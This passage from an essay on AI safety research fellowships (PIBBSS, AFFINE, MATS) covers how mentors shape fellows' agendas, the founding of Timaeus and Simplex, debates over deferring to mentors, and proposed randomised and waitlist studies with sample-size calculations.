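Ammann's diagnosis fits the 2022 results and much of what is known about how people learn research taste, since theorists who have no way to test their ideas get hardly any feedback. But PIBBSS's advantage is that its fellows don't all make the same assumptions, and they may start to if every project has to apply to today's language models.

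### Peer teaching and taught courses

AFFINE, a month-long seminar for 30 people in 2026, relied even less on individual mentors than PIBBSS did. Its organisers argue that good mentors are scarce and that pairing each newcomer with one discourages independence. Mentors gave talks and advice, but participants learned mostly from each other, using an app to announce which topics they could explain.

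The organisers also told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but found that participants didn't believe this. It helped to say outright that the seminar was for ambitious theory, on which nobody could make much progress in a month.

Participants gave AFFINE an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it. The organisers admit they can't measure freer thinking, which was their main goal. Participants would rate an enjoyable month among clever people highly even if they all left with the same mistaken ideas.

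*AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) called for more agenda incubators and gave as examples Refine, which had ended after one cohort, and a residency that PIBBSS ran with Iliad, an organisation for mathematical alignment research. According to Iliad's *Announcing*, the residency has since become two programmes, a month of taught coursework and a three-month fellowship with mentors. Applicants can do the fellowship without the course, but doing well in the course is one way in. The residency now looks less like an incubator and more like an ordinary fellowship, with more teaching beforehand.

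### Agendas that fellows started

Some new agendas have come from ordinary fellowships. In 2023, MATS named three alumni who had started teams or organisations. One started a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another started Leap Labs, and Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research. Because these are the successes, they can show where the ideas came from but not how often fellows start something new.

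Jesse Hoogland is the executive director of Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training while he was a fellow in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI. He then helped organise two conferences, which led to an agenda called developmental interpretability.

The mathematics rests on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded long before Hoogland's fellowship. When Timaeus launched in 2023, its founders hoped to find phase transitions, points in training where a network's structure changes abruptly, and use them to detect dangerous capabilities or values as they form. They acknowledged that nobody knew how common such transitions were.

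Hubinger also advised Timaeus, and he and Kidd were two of the four main donors behind its first grant of $142,000. His interest in deception may also have influenced what Hoogland wanted to detect. A study that compared only the methods of mentor and fellow would find a large difference and miss that the mentor had helped fund the fellow's work.

Simplex's founders, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, use computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what an ideal predictor has to remember about the past. They described how they came to it in episode 36 of the podcast AXRP (2024). Riechers had learned the theory from Jim Crutchfield, one of its main developers, first as an undergraduate and then as a doctoral student. Shai was a neuroscientist who had come across it years earlier but had never found a way to use it.

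Neither got the idea from an AI safety mentor. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another researcher, emailed Riechers out of the blue to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded crazy, because the theory describes systems that change over time and the networks behind language models seemed too static. Oldenziel eventually persuaded him that it could apply to how a model's state changes as it reads a text.

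*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, by Shai, Marzen and colleagues, tested a theoretical prediction about the activations of trained transformers. Suppose a hidden process with several possible states generates a text. An ideal observer would assign each state a probability and update it after every word. The theory predicts the geometric pattern these probabilities form, and the experiments found that pattern in the activations.

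By then Riechers had been a MATS fellow, which he says taught him the machine learning he lacked, and PIBBSS had supported Shai as an affiliate. So Simplex did inherit a mentor's agenda, but the mentor was a physicist. This is the best case for recruiting people trained in other fields, who arrive with research taste that AI safety mentors didn't give them.

It may also have helped them notice a gap in the research. In the 2024 interview, Shai asked why nobody had rigorous benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, with data or a model whose true features were known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ran such a test in 2026.

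Hobbhahn trained at MATS, but that doesn't establish where Apollo's agenda came from. Comparing Apollo's first research plans with what Hobbhahn's mentor had written before the fellowship would help settle the question.

Former fellows soon become mentors. Hoogland is now a MATS mentor, and MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai* invites fellows to lead a relevant project of their choice. Timaeus researchers are also starting an organisation with members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. Hoogland says the organisation should have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. At that size, it could be training people in an agenda that was a departure a few years ago.

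### How far fellows should defer

MATS's advice to fellows about their mentors' views is "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn the mentor's view of the problem thoroughly but treat the project as their own. In 2023, Kidd defended this advice against the criticism that fellows would adopt their mentors' assumptions without examining them. He pointed out that fellows spend far more time with each other than with their mentors, which exposes them to ideas from other streams.

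One commenter thought that this undervalued deference to experienced researchers. If newcomers don't learn from them, they will learn from other newcomers, who know just as little. And if the field has made progress, some people in it know more than beginners, and beginners should start by trusting them. On this view, AI safety needs more mentors who are willing to teach.

Kidd largely agreed. He said that if nobody learns the experts' views, a field fills up with naive and overconfident opinions and novices keep making the same basic mistakes, but if everybody learns them and stops there, the field gets stuck in its existing agendas. MATS tries to avoid the first problem by selecting people who can learn a mentor's views, and the second by making them examine and debate those views. At the time, it generally didn't accept fellows without mentors.

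The two sides mostly disagree about timing. Experience at Refine and PIBBSS supports the commenter's view of the early months, since the participants who knew least about alignment or research needed the most structure. But a fellow who defers for 12 weeks, gets an endorsement and takes a job on the same agenda may never reach the later stage, so a programme has to schedule that stage.

Fellows also need enough general knowledge to disagree with a mentor. A critic replying to Kidd's 2025 post complained that half of recent MATS fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd said this was wrong in his experience, but agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy, which he considers an improvement. MATS's strategy workshops have had low attendance, and according to Kidd, most of the technical mentors the critic rates highly think people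 can learn strategy and research taste on the job. People can learn this way if they get to see which agendas succeed, but in most jobs that takes years.

A mentor can check whether a fellow has done more than defer by asking the fellow to state the mentor's view in terms the mentor accepts, and then to name a result that would make the fellow abandon it. Ines could probably have stated the view but not named such a result.

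### A randomised trial

Nobody knows whether any of these changes would change what fellows later work on. A trial could first measure how much the choice of stream affects their later work.

In each cohort, MATS would find applicants whom two streams would both accept and who would be happy with either. For each applicant, the organisers would toss a coin to label one stream A and the other B, then toss again to decide which one the applicant joins. Three years later, they would check whether each applicant is working on the agenda of their stream A. Applicants who would have ended up doing so anyway should be equally common among those assigned to A and those assigned to B, so a difference beyond chance in how many work on A's agenda would be an effect of the assignment.

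Suppose 60% of those assigned to A are working on its agenda, compared with 40% of those assigned to B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84√(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6))² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

Here 0.5 is the average of the two shares, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the desired power. Detecting a smaller effect would take far more people, about 390 in each group for a difference between 50% and 40%.

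Each group would need more than 97 people. Fellows in the same stream influence each other, so ten fellows from one stream provide less information than ten from different streams. If this raised the requirement by 30%, and the organisers lost track of 15% of people, each group would need about 150. With 30 suitable applicants per cohort and three cohorts a year, recruitment would take a little over three years, and the last results would arrive three years after that. Several programmes could shorten recruitment by running it together.

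The organisers would have to decide in advance what counts as working on an agenda. Every six months, they could ask each person for a paragraph on their current project, including unpublished work. Raters who don't know the assignments could then compare it with what each mentor wrote before the fellowship. They should score the question, the method and the main assumptions separately. People who switched streams would still count in the group they were randomly assigned to, and people who left AI safety would count as not working on the agenda.

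This would measure whether fellows are influenced by their stream, including its other fellows as well as the mentor, but not whether their taste improves. To test that, at the start and end of the fellowship the organisers could give all the fellows descriptions of 20 finished but unpublished projects and ask how likely each was to produce a clear result. The mentors would make the same forecasts. If fellows move closer to their mentor's forecasts but no closer to the actual results, they have learned to agree with the mentor. The test covers only projects with quick results, so it would be weak evidence of taste in agendas.

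The same fellows could help test the design choices. A second coin toss could decide who gets a second mentor, and a third could decide who gets outside critics. Everyone would contribute to all three comparisons, so the trial would need no extra participants unless the changes strongly affect each other.

Random assignment would give streams less control over whom they take. A mentor with a clear favourite wouldn't want that person assigned elsewhere at random, so the trial would have to leave favourites out, and its results might not apply to them.

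### Comparing fellows with the waitlist

MATS could start a cheaper study now. For summer 2026, it made about 120 offers and put about 63 other applicants on a waitlist. Following both groups for three years would show how their careers differ, and the comparison would be much fairer than one with all 2,200 applicants.

The two groups may be more alike than their rankings suggest. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows. A coding test strongly predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings, partly because mentors rated only admitted fellows, who were all fairly strong. Even so, luck probably decided many of the close cases.

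Even so, mentors preferred the people they made offers to, perhaps for reasons that aren't in the records. Some waitlisted applicants will have joined another fellowship, so the study would compare MATS with the next best option, not with no training. It couldn't show whether fellows follow their mentor's agenda, because people on the waitlist had no mentor. For an outcome that about half of people reach, groups of this size would give MATS an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 22 percentage points or more.

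A lottery would remove the first problem, because winners and losers would differ at the start only by chance. When a fellow drops out, a stream could draw the replacement at random from the waitlisted applicants it considers good enough. If 15 places opened up this way in each cohort, and every waitlist were as long as the one in summer 2026, two years of lotteries would produce 90 winners and 288 losers, enough to detect a gap of about 17 percentage points between the groups.
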